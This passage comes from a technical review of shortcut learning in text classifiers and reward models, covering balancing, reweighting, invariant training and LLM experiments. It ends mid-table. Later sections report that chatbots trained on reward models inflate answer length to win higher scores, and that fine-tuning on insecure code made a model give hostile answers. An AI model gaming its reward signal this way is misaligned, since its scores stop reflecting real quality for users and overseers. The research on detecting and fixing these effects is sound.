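Heavier rewriting makes machine writing easier to recognise. In Kesgin and Amasyali's plots, the texts in which BERT could change every word were partly separated from the real ones. The plots cover only 100 texts per dataset, but they suggest that a classifier could learn the difference. That difference becomes a cue if one class contains more machine-written text than the other. Suppose two classes are the same size, and half the texts in class A are rewrites but only a tenth of those in class B. A model that recognises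 rewrites perfectly, and assigns them to A and everything else to B, would be right 70 per cent of the time without using the content.

### Why confidence checks protect the shortcut

Wu and colleagues, like Kesgin and Amasyali, guarded against wrong labels by keeping only the rewrites that a classifier trained on the original data labelled confidently. If that classifier has learned the shortcut, it will tend to reject the rewrites meant to correct that shortcut.

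The length experiments show how large this effect could be. With 50 per cent overlap, Baillargeon and Lamontagne's Amazon model correctly classified 98 per cent of the reviews that followed the length rule but 38 per cent of those that broke it. If this model were used to check 1,000 correctly labelled rewrites, half of which broke the rule, and did as well on them as on real reviews, 490 of the rewrites that followed the rule would pass, along with 190 of those that broke it. The share of rewrites that break the rule would fall from 50 per cent before the check to 28 per cent after it. At zero overlap, no rewrites that broke the rule would pass.

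The check can also let wrong labels through. If filling a mask turns a long negative review positive, the old label is wrong but still fits the rule that long reviews are negative. A model that relies on length may confidently predict "negative", so the bad rewrite stays in the data.

A stricter threshold may not help. Kesgin and Amasyali found that keeping the 80 per cent of rewrites with the lowest classifier loss gave 62.9 per cent accuracy on news categories, but keeping only the lowest quarter gave 59.3 per cent. Accuracy without any rewrites was 59.0 per cent, so the rewrites that were easiest to classify added almost nothing.

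A classifier trained on length-matched reviews would be safer for checking rewrites. If matching is impossible, the developer can group the rewrites by label and cue, rank them within each group, and keep the same share of each group. This stops the check from removing mainly the rewrites that contradict the shortcut, but people still need to check each group for wrong labels.

### Checks before and after treatment

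A developer should compare a filter with random deletion that leaves the same number of examples in each class. Training on both sets several times separates the effect of which examples the filter removes from the effect of having less data. In the sexism study, random deletion lowered every score, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the gains from deleting hard texts. The comparison should include accuracy for each combination of label and cue, and the number of examples left in each.

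People should relabel random samples of the deleted and remaining examples without seeing the existing labels. If label errors are much more common among the remaining examples, the filter is concentrating errors in the data it keeps. Reading the deleted examples also shows whether the filter is removing clear cases, rare kinds of text or counterfactuals.

For rewrites, the sample should mix the output of every method with unaltered originals, and the checkers should not be told which is which. *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* sets a useful example by using 165 examples per method, spread evenly over every combination of question and label. At an accuracy of 88 per cent, a random sample of 165 has a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 9 for a sample of 50. The checkers should also be able to mark a text as incoherent.

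Finally, the developer should train one classifier on the original data and another on the treated data, giving both only the cue, such as the text's length or the hypothesis. Each should be tested on held-out examples from the same version of the data it was trained on, with every original and its rewrites on the same side of the split. If the second classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label, the cue no longer predicts the label in a way the classifier can use. For rewritten data, the developer should also train a third classifier to distinguish rewrites from originals. If it succeeds and the classes contain different shares of rewrites, the treatment has added a new cue.

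## Why can a model stay biased after its data has been balanced?

Balancing evens out only the cues a developer has listed. A model can still learn from unlisted cues, or from combinations of words that appear more often with some labels than others. In the largest test of this, Serrano and colleagues balanced thousands of words across labels at once. On two of three datasets, models trained on the balanced data still showed strong evidence of bias towards the labels those words originally went with.

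### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano and colleagues kept every training example but changed how much each one counts. They gave each example a share of the total weight and looked for shares that satisfy, for every word and label,

(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels).

An optimiser adjusts the weights of the examples to minimise the squared deviations from this target. Training then multiplies each example's loss by its weight. To meet the target for "nobody" in SNLI, each of the 13 non-contradiction examples would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction.

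Changing an example's weight affects every word in it, so the optimiser has to trade off the balance of one word against that of another. The table shows the average label imbalance for all words that occur at least 100 times and for 200 randomly chosen word pairs.

| Dataset | Words | Single words, before → after (points) | Word pairs, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 12.2 |
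| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 → 1.2 | 13.4 → 17.3 |
| Quora question pairs | 4,386 | 15.4 → 4.7 | 21.5 → 22.4 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 2.2 → 8.4 | not reported |

The average imbalance in SNLI fell by less than a third, although it often fell far more for the most biased words. Reweighting made the imbalance in MultiNLI worse, so Serrano and colleagues trained no models on that dataset. The optimiser probably failed to find a good solution, since equal weights would have kept the imbalance at 2.2 points. Serrano and colleagues suggest instead that a dataset with so little bias is hard to improve.

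### Testing for leftover bias

Serrano and colleagues then tested the trained models on ordinary held-out data. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics, leaving out very common words such as "the". They sorted the test examples containing these words into a usual-label group, where the example has the label associated with the word, and an unusual-label group, where it has a different label. For instance, a contradiction containing "nobody" goes into the usual-label group, and an entailed pair containing it goes into the unusual-label group. An example with several listed words can belong to both. A model that relies on the words should be more accurate on the usual-label group.

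A permutation test measures how likely such a difference is to arise by chance. Suppose a model correctly classifies all six examples with the usual label but only two of the six with an unusual label. There are 495 ways to distribute eight correct answers among 12 examples, and in 15 of them all six usual-label examples are correct. The p-value is therefore 15/495, or about 0.03.

They fine-tuned a large RoBERTa three times on each version of the data. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, from scratch once on each version.

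| Dataset | Model | p-value, equal weights | p-value, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| SNLI | LSTM | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| QNLI | LSTM | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quora | RoBERTa | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Quora | LSTM | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

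After reweighting, the evidence of bias in RoBERTa became weaker on all three datasets but remained very strong on SNLI and Quora. Pretraining can't be the only cause, because the LSTMs weren't pretrained and were biased too. On Quora, the evidence against the LSTM even became stronger, although the paper describes the LSTMs' p-values as rising, which would mean weaker evidence. Reweighting did better on QNLI, where RoBERTa's bias was hard to detect beforehand and undetectable afterwards. QNLI's words also came closest to balance.

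A p-value depends on the number of test examples as well as the size of the difference, and Serrano and colleagues don't report accuracy for the two groups. Readers therefore can't tell whether the remaining accuracy gaps are one percentage point or twenty.

The gap may also come from poor examples rather than a shortcut. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so hypotheses containing "favorite" are mostly neutral. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the non-neutral ones are poor examples, which would make them hard to learn from. If the test data has similar examples, even a model that ignored the word "favorite" would do worse on them.

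### What carries over to deletion

Giving the exceptions extra weight doesn't make them more varied. A large model can memorise the 13 exceptions for "nobody" and still predict "contradiction" when the word appears in new text. RoBERTa made 15 passes through the data, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise them.

Extra weight may also create new cues. If "Nobody is on the beach" is a heavily weighted exception labelled entailment, "the beach" becomes associated with entailment too. Serrano and colleagues suggest that such word pairs bring the old bias back into the model, but they did not test whether the models used the pairs. Part of the increase in imbalance may simply be due to a few heavily weighted examples dominating the average for a rare pair.

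Deletion, by contrast, removes most of the examples from which a model learns the shortcut. The model could no longer learn the rule from thousands of contradictions while memorising 13 exceptions. But deletion adds no new exceptions, and it leaves word pairs uneven unless the developer balances them too.

Serrano and colleagues did not use generated text because it might introduce its own artefacts. Their experiment is therefore least informative about generated text, which can supply new and varied exceptions. The experiment best supports their conclusion that changing the existing data may not be enough when the change is reweighting single words in short English texts.

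### A balanced cue can still leave a shortcut

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show two other ways balancing can fail. They trained image classifiers to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and added red or blue noise as a cue. They tested the classifiers on images in which the colour was unrelated to the digit.

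| Training images | Average accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Colour balanced | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Colour balanced, but a second cue left in | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Hidden factor balanced, but colour depends on factor and label | 67.2 | 0.0 |

Balancing worked well when colour was the only cue. But when the position of a green cross also predicted the label, balancing the colours did not remove that second cue. Text classifiers face the same problem. In Nabi's length-matched examples, vocabulary still predicted the label.

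In the last row, the researchers balanced a factor that the classifier never saw directly. Suppose the factor is 0 or 1 equally often for both small and large digits, and the noise is red when the digit is small and the factor is 0, and blue otherwise. Red noise then always comes with a small digit, and two of the three combinations that produce blue noise have a large digit. A classifier that answers "small" for red and "large" for blue is right 75 per cent of the time, even though the factor itself is independent of the label.

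Schrouff and colleagues also tested BERT on predicting whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful. They added endings to common words, changing "the" to "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", so that the ending predicted the label. On reviews where the ending was uninformative, balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2 to 39.9 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. Their theory suggests that a penalty during training can work better than balancing for this kind of task, but that balancing the data first can interfere with the penalty.

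### Two toy datasets

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make a more general argument. They point out that balancing single words leaves word pairs as possible shortcuts, while balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to learn. This dataset is balanced for single words:

| Training text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
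| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can classify all four examples correctly by memorising the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". It would have no basis for labelling "good" on its own, which contains none of the memorised pairs.

Balancing pairs creates the opposite problem. In the XOR function, the label is 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1:

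| Input | Original label | Label of the example added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original data is already balanced for single digits, and a model can learn the function from it. Once every pair also occurs with both labels, no classifier can do better than 50 per cent.

The two datasets have the same structure. The reviews become the XOR table if "very", "good" and a positive label are coded as 0, and "not", "bad" and a negative label as 1. The word pairs that serve as a shortcut in the reviews are therefore also the only signal in them. Testing on new text is the only way to tell whether a model has memorised phrases or learned how "not" works.

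Balancing pairs can leave some signal in longer inputs. Suppose the label depends on whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. Each digit and each pair is balanced, but all three together determine the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing all combinations up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. They leave open whether balancing only shorter combinations could remove the shortcuts while keeping the task learnable.

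Schwartz and Stanovsky worry that filtering with ever stronger models will strip more and more patterns from datasets, because stronger models can find subtler ones to delete. As evidence of an arms race, they cite benchmarks that were filtered to be hard but that newer models soon solved. On one common-sense benchmark, HellaSWAG, the best score rose from 47 to 93 per cent. They attribute such gains to subtler cues, but better language understanding would also raise the scores. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, add that filtering biased examples out of training data can hide how well models can overcome biases.

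### Which correlations should a model learn?

Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, but they acknowledge that choosing single words as the features to balance is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument to phrases, because sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. If every feature that can mislead a model counts as spurious, then almost everything the model could learn from is spurious.

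Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that models should keep some of these correlations. Readers constantly fill in what a text leaves out, for example by assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but it is a sensible default when nothing in the text contradicts it. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would learn no such default. They would rather add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that models learn when context overrides the default.

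The disagreement depends partly on how well models learn those exceptions. If a model associates "amazing" with praise but also handles "not amazing" correctly, the correlation does little harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a discouraging example. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier labelled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99 per cent confidence, although the surprise could equally have been unpleasant. They use this to argue that models should be able to decline to answer.

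It is more useful for a developer to ask whether a correlation will hold where the classifier is used, as with length in the insurance claims. Social stereotypes are an exception, because a developer may want to remove them even if they hold in the real world. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept this exception and agree that partial balancing can improve generalisation. They object only to relying on balancing to remove every shortcut.

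Gardner and colleagues offer a guide for balancing single words by editing texts. Suppose a share *p* of the texts containing a word have a positive label, and an edit leaves the word in place but reverses the label with probability *s*. If the edits don't depend on the word, the share among the edited texts is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

The share after editing equals one half when *s* = 0.5, whatever the original share *p*. When every edit reverses the label, the share becomes 1 − *p*, so the imbalance only changes direction. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, the median reversal rate across words was 43 per cent, and almost no word was still significantly biased. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited texts were about as biased as the originals. The formula assumes that edits are independent of the words, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic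 for human editors.

### Cues of style and subject

Some cues don't consist of particular words. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a benchmark with seven kinds of cue. In one version of the Yelp data, the share of reviews containing "honestly" rises by 25 percentage points with each star, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. Another version replaces "honestly" with any of 15 synonymous phrases, and in a third the cue is a mention of a country or city.

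To create style cues, they had Llama 2 rewrite reviews in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For topic cues, they used beer reviews, where the task is to rate how the beer feels in the mouth. They added either a passage about aroma or appearance, whose topic predicted the mouthfeel rating, or a passage about aroma whose own rating matched it.

The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, on test data with the same cue and with the cue reversed. A2R and CR try to select the parts of a text that justify the label and base the prediction on them. AFR retrains BERT's output layer with more weight on examples that the model had predicted poorly.

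| Cue | BERT | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 62.5 → 31.4 | 53.6 → 43.8 | 53.3 → 32.4 | 63.8 → 32.9 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 63.4 → 43.1 | 50.8 → 45.9 | 52.3 → 37.0 | 64.1 → 42.3 |
| Country or city | 65.2 → 31.8 | 50.5 → 50.1 | 55.6 → 38.3 | 64.3 → 35.4 |
| Formal or casual | 61.2 → 39.7 | 51.1 → 19.1 | 51.6 → 41.3 | 60.4 → 40.5 |
| Author's style | 60.5 → 27.1 | 48.9 → 12.7 | 49.6 → 28.0 | 59.8 → 28.2 |
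| Aroma or appearance | 78.6 → 65.8 | 66.3 → 47.4 | 68.0 → 62.0 | 76.5 → 61.2 |
| Rating of aroma | 90.5 → 69.4 | 77.5 → 61.0 | 78.1 → 57.0 | 88.9 → 66.7 |

None of the methods was robust to every cue. A2R was almost unaffected by the country or city, probably because it selects whole sentences and could skip the one that named the place. It did much worse than BERT on style, which runs through every sentence. CR's scores usually dropped less than BERT's, but they were about 10 points lower than BERT's with the cue intact.

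Three Llama models also scored lower when each cue was reversed, and a larger model's score did not always drop less. When "honestly" was reversed, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 72.3 to 16.1, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell only from 51.4 to 47.2.

Zhou and colleagues also used artificial cues, and did not test whether balancing words would remove them. But weakening the cues usually made the drop smaller, which supports partial balancing. In an analysis of 100 reviews, "honestly" pushed BERT towards the top rating about a third as strongly when it appeared a fifth less often in training.

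### Can a different training method solve the problem?

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the solution may be to change how models learn. Invariant risk minimisation does this by penalising rules whose reliability varies between parts of the data. Unlike product-of-experts training, it doesn't need a model of the shortcut.

The version that Grunenwald and colleagues tested minimises

Σ*ₑ* [*Rₑ* + λ(d*Rₑ*/d*w*)²],

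where *Rₑ* is the average loss in part *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor *w* multiplies all the classifier's scores and is fixed at 1. The derivative is zero only if making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that part.

Suppose a classifier uses only length, which gives the right answer for 70 per cent of texts in one part and 90 per cent in the other. Ordinary training would give it 80 per cent confidence in both, which is too high for the first part and too low for the second. The losses for the two parts add up to about 1.0, and the penalty adds 3.8 at λ = 100, the value used in the main experiments, for a total of about 4.8. A classifier that ignores length and gives both classes a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of about 1.4 and no penalty, so minimising the total favours ignoring length. A rule based on content that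 works equally well in both parts can make confident predictions without any penalty.

Grunenwald and colleagues tried this on three tasks: predicting whether a book review is helpful, which topic a news article covers, and whether a film is a thriller or a romance. They created a cue for each task in three ways. They inserted words that depended on the label, inserted words that shared a hidden cause with the label, or selected examples so that an existing feature predicted the label.

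| Cue | Task | Cue reversed, standard → invariant (%) | In-distribution, standard → invariant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words follow the label | Books | 11.7 → 67.2 | 81.4 → 75.8 |
| Inserted words follow the label | News | 41.7 → 79.8 | 81.0 → 76.9 |
| Inserted words follow the label | Films | 14.7 → 72.8 | 81.2 → 79.0 |
| Hidden common cause | Books | 50.1 → 63.8 | 86.9 → 83.3 |
| Hidden common cause | News | 24.4 → 69.9 | 86.2 → 74.5 |
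| Hidden common cause | Films | 62.2 → 69.1 | 74.0 → 71.8 |
| Selection by star rating | Books | 54.4 → 72.1 | 84.3 → 78.8 |
| Selection by length | News | 75.6 → 83.6 | 92.6 → 88.1 |
| Selection by length | Films | 20.9 → 70.1 | 79.4 → 71.6 |

In every setting, invariant training did better on the test with the cue reversed and worse on the in-distribution test. For film length, the gap between the two tests shrank from 58.5 points to 1.5, so the classifier had almost stopped using length.

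Wrong training labels may have inflated the 49-point gain on short romances and long thrillers. In the tuning runs, the gain was less than 17 points with clean labels and almost 48 when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

The tuning results also conflict with the main ones for cues with a hidden common cause. Standard training is ahead at every penalty strength in the tuning results, but behind by 7 to 46 points in the main ones. The tuning scores look more like in-distribution accuracies, so they may be mislabelled. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose the penalty strength by accuracy with the cue reversed, which a developer who doesn't know the cue could not measure.

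A strong penalty can overcorrect when a cue has a meaning of its own. In one experiment, actor names predicted the sentiment of film reviews: Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Invariant training raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names inserted from 57.4 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered it on unmodified reviews from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent. Inserting the misleading name into positive reviews now improved accuracy by five points, so the classifier was still responding to names, but in the opposite direction.

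### Why those gains may not carry over

Grunenwald and colleagues trained only DistilBERT's output layer. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned all of BERT and found much smaller gains from invariant training. In a toy version of NLI, it raised a small network's accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when the cue was reversed. They then added tags to SNLI that predicted the label in training but pointed to a wrong label in the test. Invariant training raised BERT's accuracy only from 79.2 to 83.5 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for a model trained without tags. Results varied widely between runs, and the method worked reliably only when the cue was strong and common and the dataset was large.

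*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can very nearly meet the method's objective and still rely on unstable features for most test inputs. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical form of the method can miss the right rule even in very simple problems. It can then do worse on new data than standard training, and random variation in the sample makes this more likely.

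The method also depends on dividing the data into parts that differ in the right way. As Grunenwald and colleagues made the parts more alike, accuracy with the cue reversed tended to fall. Natural divisions of a dataset may not differ enough. Dranker and colleagues found limited benefits when they used MultiNLI's genres as the parts, perhaps because workers wrote all the hypotheses under similar instructions.

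Differences in how common each label is across parts of the data can also cause problems. When the label shapes the text, as a film's genre shapes its plot summary, how confident the classifier should be depends on how common each label is. If thrillers are common in one part and rare in another, the penalty can discourage even a sound rule based on content. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the classes equal in size.

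Invariant training therefore still requires a developer to arrange the data. The film experiment doesn't show that it works better than filtering, because Grunenwald and colleagues did not train a classifier on films filtered to match the classes on length. Length agreed with genre for about 80 per cent of the training films, so this filtering would have kept about 40 per cent of them.

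## Do the results hold for large language models and reward models?

Most of the experiments so far used encoders from 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Many developers now classify text with a large language model, either by putting labelled examples in its prompt or by fine-tuning it. These models can learn the same shortcuts, although in one direct comparison a model with 7 billion parameters relied on them much less than a small encoder. Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, have a well-documented bias toward longer answers, and researchers have tested fixes to the training data more thoroughly on them.

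### Length bias in a prompt

In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji tested whether a model picks up a length cue from its prompt alone. They used seven two-label datasets for NLI, sentiment and paraphrase detection. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples, the eight longest from one class and the eight shortest from the other. In HANS, the short examples averaged 13 tokens and the long ones 27. The five models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, had 2.7 to 8 billion parameters.

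The researchers sorted the test examples into six groups by length. Accuracy was lower when a test example's length differed from that of its class's examples in the prompt. The paper charts these accuracies without giving exact figures. In follow-up tests, the length bias generally appeared with about eight examples in the prompt and usually grew as the prompt expanded to 32, although the extra examples were less extreme in length. Llama 3 still showed some bias on HANS when the average lengths of the two classes differed by only two or three tokens. In a family of models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more or less biased.

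Schoch and Ji also tried to correct a length bias through prompts, by fine-tuning Llama 3 on 200 examples with the bias and then putting 16 new examples in its prompt. Randomly chosen examples counteracted the bias, but examples with the opposite length pattern did not, because the model followed the new pattern instead. A developer should therefore balance the lengths of the examples in a prompt rather than try to offset one bias with another. Random choice works only if the pool of examples is balanced, which the insurance files were not. It is also unclear whether 16 examples could undo a bias learned from hundreds of thousands of texts.

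### Concept cues in Llama 2

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied cues that are concepts rather than particular words. For example, most Yelp reviews that mention food are positive, and "salsa" and "Thai steak" both count as food. They had ChatGPT label the concepts in each text. On a restaurant dataset with human labels for "service", ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones 90.4 per cent of the time.

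They measure a concept's bias as the change in accuracy it causes on positive texts minus the change it causes on negative texts. If mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews by two points and lowers it on negative ones by four, the bias is 2 − (−4) = 6 points. With more than two labels, they average over all pairs of labels.

One experiment deleted every text in which a concept appeared with its less common label. Across 12 concepts in four sentiment datasets, the average size of the bias rose from 3.5 to 8.6 points for DistilBERT, but only from 3.6 to 4.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The contrast was greater for yes-or-no questions about a passage, where the training set had only 2,393 examples. When the concept was "history", DistilBERT's bias rose from 5.2 to 50.6 points and Llama 2's from 0.8 to 2.7.

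DistilBERT was less than 61 per cent accurate on those questions even without the added bias, so it had learned little else that it could use. Llama 2 was about 80 per cent accurate and had less to gain from the cue. However, the models differed in training method as well as size. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of DistilBERT but trained Llama 2 with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

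They then tried three remedies on the original datasets:

- Downsampling deletes texts that mention the concept until their labels are balanced.
- Upsampling adds texts with the rarer label, which ChatGPT has edited to mention the concept. A negative review of a zoo, for instance, gained a sentence about the limited choice in its café.
- Token removal masks the ten words most closely associated with the concept.

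They tested the remedies with both models on eight concepts from the sentiment datasets, and the table shows the average size of the bias for those concepts.

| Training data | DistilBERT (points) | Llama 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Downsampled | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Upsampled with ChatGPT | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Associated words masked | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Generated text reduced bias the most in both models, by 44 per cent in DistilBERT but only 24 per cent in Llama 2. Deletion did not change Llama 2's average bias. Under all three remedies, Llama 2's average accuracy on texts that mention these eight concepts stayed within half a point of the original.

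These averages hide large differences between concepts. For mentions of music in film reviews, Llama 2's bias rose from 5.4 points to 8.6 after deletion and 8.0 after upsampling. The paper gives one score per setting, so some of the increase may be variation between runs. The generated sentences could also have become a cue, since ChatGPT added them mainly to texts with the rarer label.

A biased prompt had less effect than biased training data. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight examples in which the concept predicted the label, its average accuracy on sentiment texts containing the concept was 76.4 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent with a balanced prompt.

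### Classifying by scoring the whole text

A language model can also classify a text by calculating how probable the text is under each label and choosing the label that makes it most probable. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found that this approach is vulnerable to shortcuts, although some researchers had expected it to resist them. They had a language model rewrite film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, so that style matched sentiment in 90 per cent of the training data. A GPT-2 classifier of this kind was almost never right on the combination of style and sentiment it handled worst, while BERT was right about 27 per cent of the time on its own worst combination.

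Their explanation is that a model that scores the whole text has to account for its style, whereas BERT needs only the features that separate the labels. They also report about 90 per cent overall accuracy for both models. If the four combinations are equally common, that figure cannot come from the same test, because zero accuracy on one combination limits overall accuracy to 75 per cent.

Developers more often have a language model read the text and then predict the label as the next word. On a dataset of toxic comments, GPT-2 models used this way did much better on their worst group than GPT-2 models that scored the whole text, and the two larger versions reached 53 and 54 per cent. GPT-2 has only about 137 million parameters, so these results are better evidence about the method of classification than about current models.

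### Keeping a cue out of the weights

A method from May 2026 changes how fine-tuning updates the model and leaves the data alone. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, call it GRASP. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA. This produces a matrix of weight changes, Δ*W*, for each adjusted part of the network.

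2. Find the strongest single direction in each matrix, described by two unit vectors *u* and *v*. Keep these vectors and discard the fine-tuned weights.

3. Fine-tune again from the start. At each step, replace the gradient *g*, which determines the next update, with *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ. This removes the part of the update that lies along the suspect direction.

The method can be used without identifying the cue. It assumes that the cue pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. It blocks new changes along the cue's direction but keeps the pretrained model's existing weight component along it.

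Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on unwanted changes in a chatbot's behaviour. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to 4.0 per cent of unrelated questions. With GRASP, the figure was zero, and the model kept 98 per cent of its performance on the coding task. In another test, they fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political subjects rose by 13.7 points with normal fine-tuning and by 6.1 with GRASP.

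These tests do not involve classification or length. The assumption about complexity may also fail for a simple classification task. If the strongest direction in a sentiment classifier's weights represents sentiment itself, GRASP would block the task and leave the shortcut. A developer could check this with gap and reverse tests before and after applying GRASP.

### Why reward models have the same problem

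A reward model learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. The usual loss for a pair is

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

where *r* is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model is therefore a classifier that predicts which of two answers won. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80 per cent of the winning answers are longer, a model can be 80 per cent accurate just by counting tokens. This is the same shortcut as labelling every long review negative.

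The consequences are worse, though, because training a chatbot means searching for answers with high scores. Singhal and colleagues measured this on the three datasets they later balanced by length. Training with the reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When they compared answers from before and after training within length bands 20 tokens wide, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers.

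They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on how close an answer is to a target length. An automated judge compared the resulting chatbots with the one they started from:

| Training signal | WebGPT, wins (%) | Stack, wins (%) | RLCD, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Length formula | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48 | 57 | 52 |

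The length formula did as well as the reward model, which suggests that the chatbots had learned little from the reward models beyond length. But length can indicate a fuller answer. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on length beat the longest-of-eight method, although its answers averaged 118 tokens against 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training led it to write more descriptive answers. The judge may favour long answers, though, so its verdicts are an imperfect measure of quality.

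### Adding mismatched answers

Deleting pairs to balance length made the reward models less accurate, but Singhal and colleagues had more success adding pairs. They took the rejected answer to a prompt and labelled it as preferred over a good answer to a different prompt. Preferred answers tend to be longer, so the new pairs probably often favour a short, relevant answer over a long, irrelevant one, although the method does not target length directly.

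| Data | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Correlation with length, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5 → 62.5 | 0.72 → 0.35 |
| Stack | 70.0 → 72.6 | 0.55 → 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80.0 → 80.0 | 0.67 → 0.43 |

The correlation fell on every dataset and accuracy did not drop, but a substantial part of the correlation remained. The added pairs train the model to take relevance into account, but none of them ranks a short relevant answer above a long relevant one, so a model can still score the longer of two relevant answers higher.

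Singhal and colleagues also found that in most of the pairs that were easy for the reward models, the longer answer was the preferred one. When a model was confident but wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. The models learned little from most of the other pairs. This may explain why bias can survive balancing, since a few easy pairs can still dominate training. But keeping only the half or so of the data where the model was less confident lowered accuracy on all three datasets, and the correlation with length on WebGPT was still 0.67.

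The next table compares these fixes to the data with changes to the chatbot's training. It shows how often the judge preferred a chatbot trained with each method to one trained normally, so 50 per cent means no difference.

| Change | WebGPT (%) | Stack (%) | RLCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: balance by length | not reported | 57 | 44 |
| Data: add mismatched answers | 49 | 58 | 44 |
| Training: penalise length | failed | failed | 44 |
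| Training: stay closer to the original chatbot | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| Training: rescale the rewards | 49 | 46 | 41 |

Changing the data clearly did more on Stack, where balancing also shortened the average answer from 257 to 148 tokens. On the other two datasets, no change in the table beat normal training.

### A larger test of data against objective

Liu and colleagues used mismatched answers on a larger scale, with 700,000 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter model. For each original pair, they borrowed answers from two other prompts. They labeled an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as a tie. This gives 14 new pairs for every original.

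Most of these pairs are too easy to teach the model much, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This filter selects examples that contradict the biased model, whereas confidence checks tend to remove them and so protect the shortcut. Keeping them is reasonably safe here because the labels follow from how the pairs were made, provided the original rejected answer was at least acceptable. The final training set had 2.4 million examples.

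The researchers compared the result with ODIN, which changes the training objective. ODIN trains one output to track length and another to track quality independently of length, then discards the length output. The researchers used each reward model to choose training answers for a chatbot. The win rates in the table come from an automated comparison with GPT-4, and the adjusted rate corrects statistically for length.

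| Reward model | Adjusted win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
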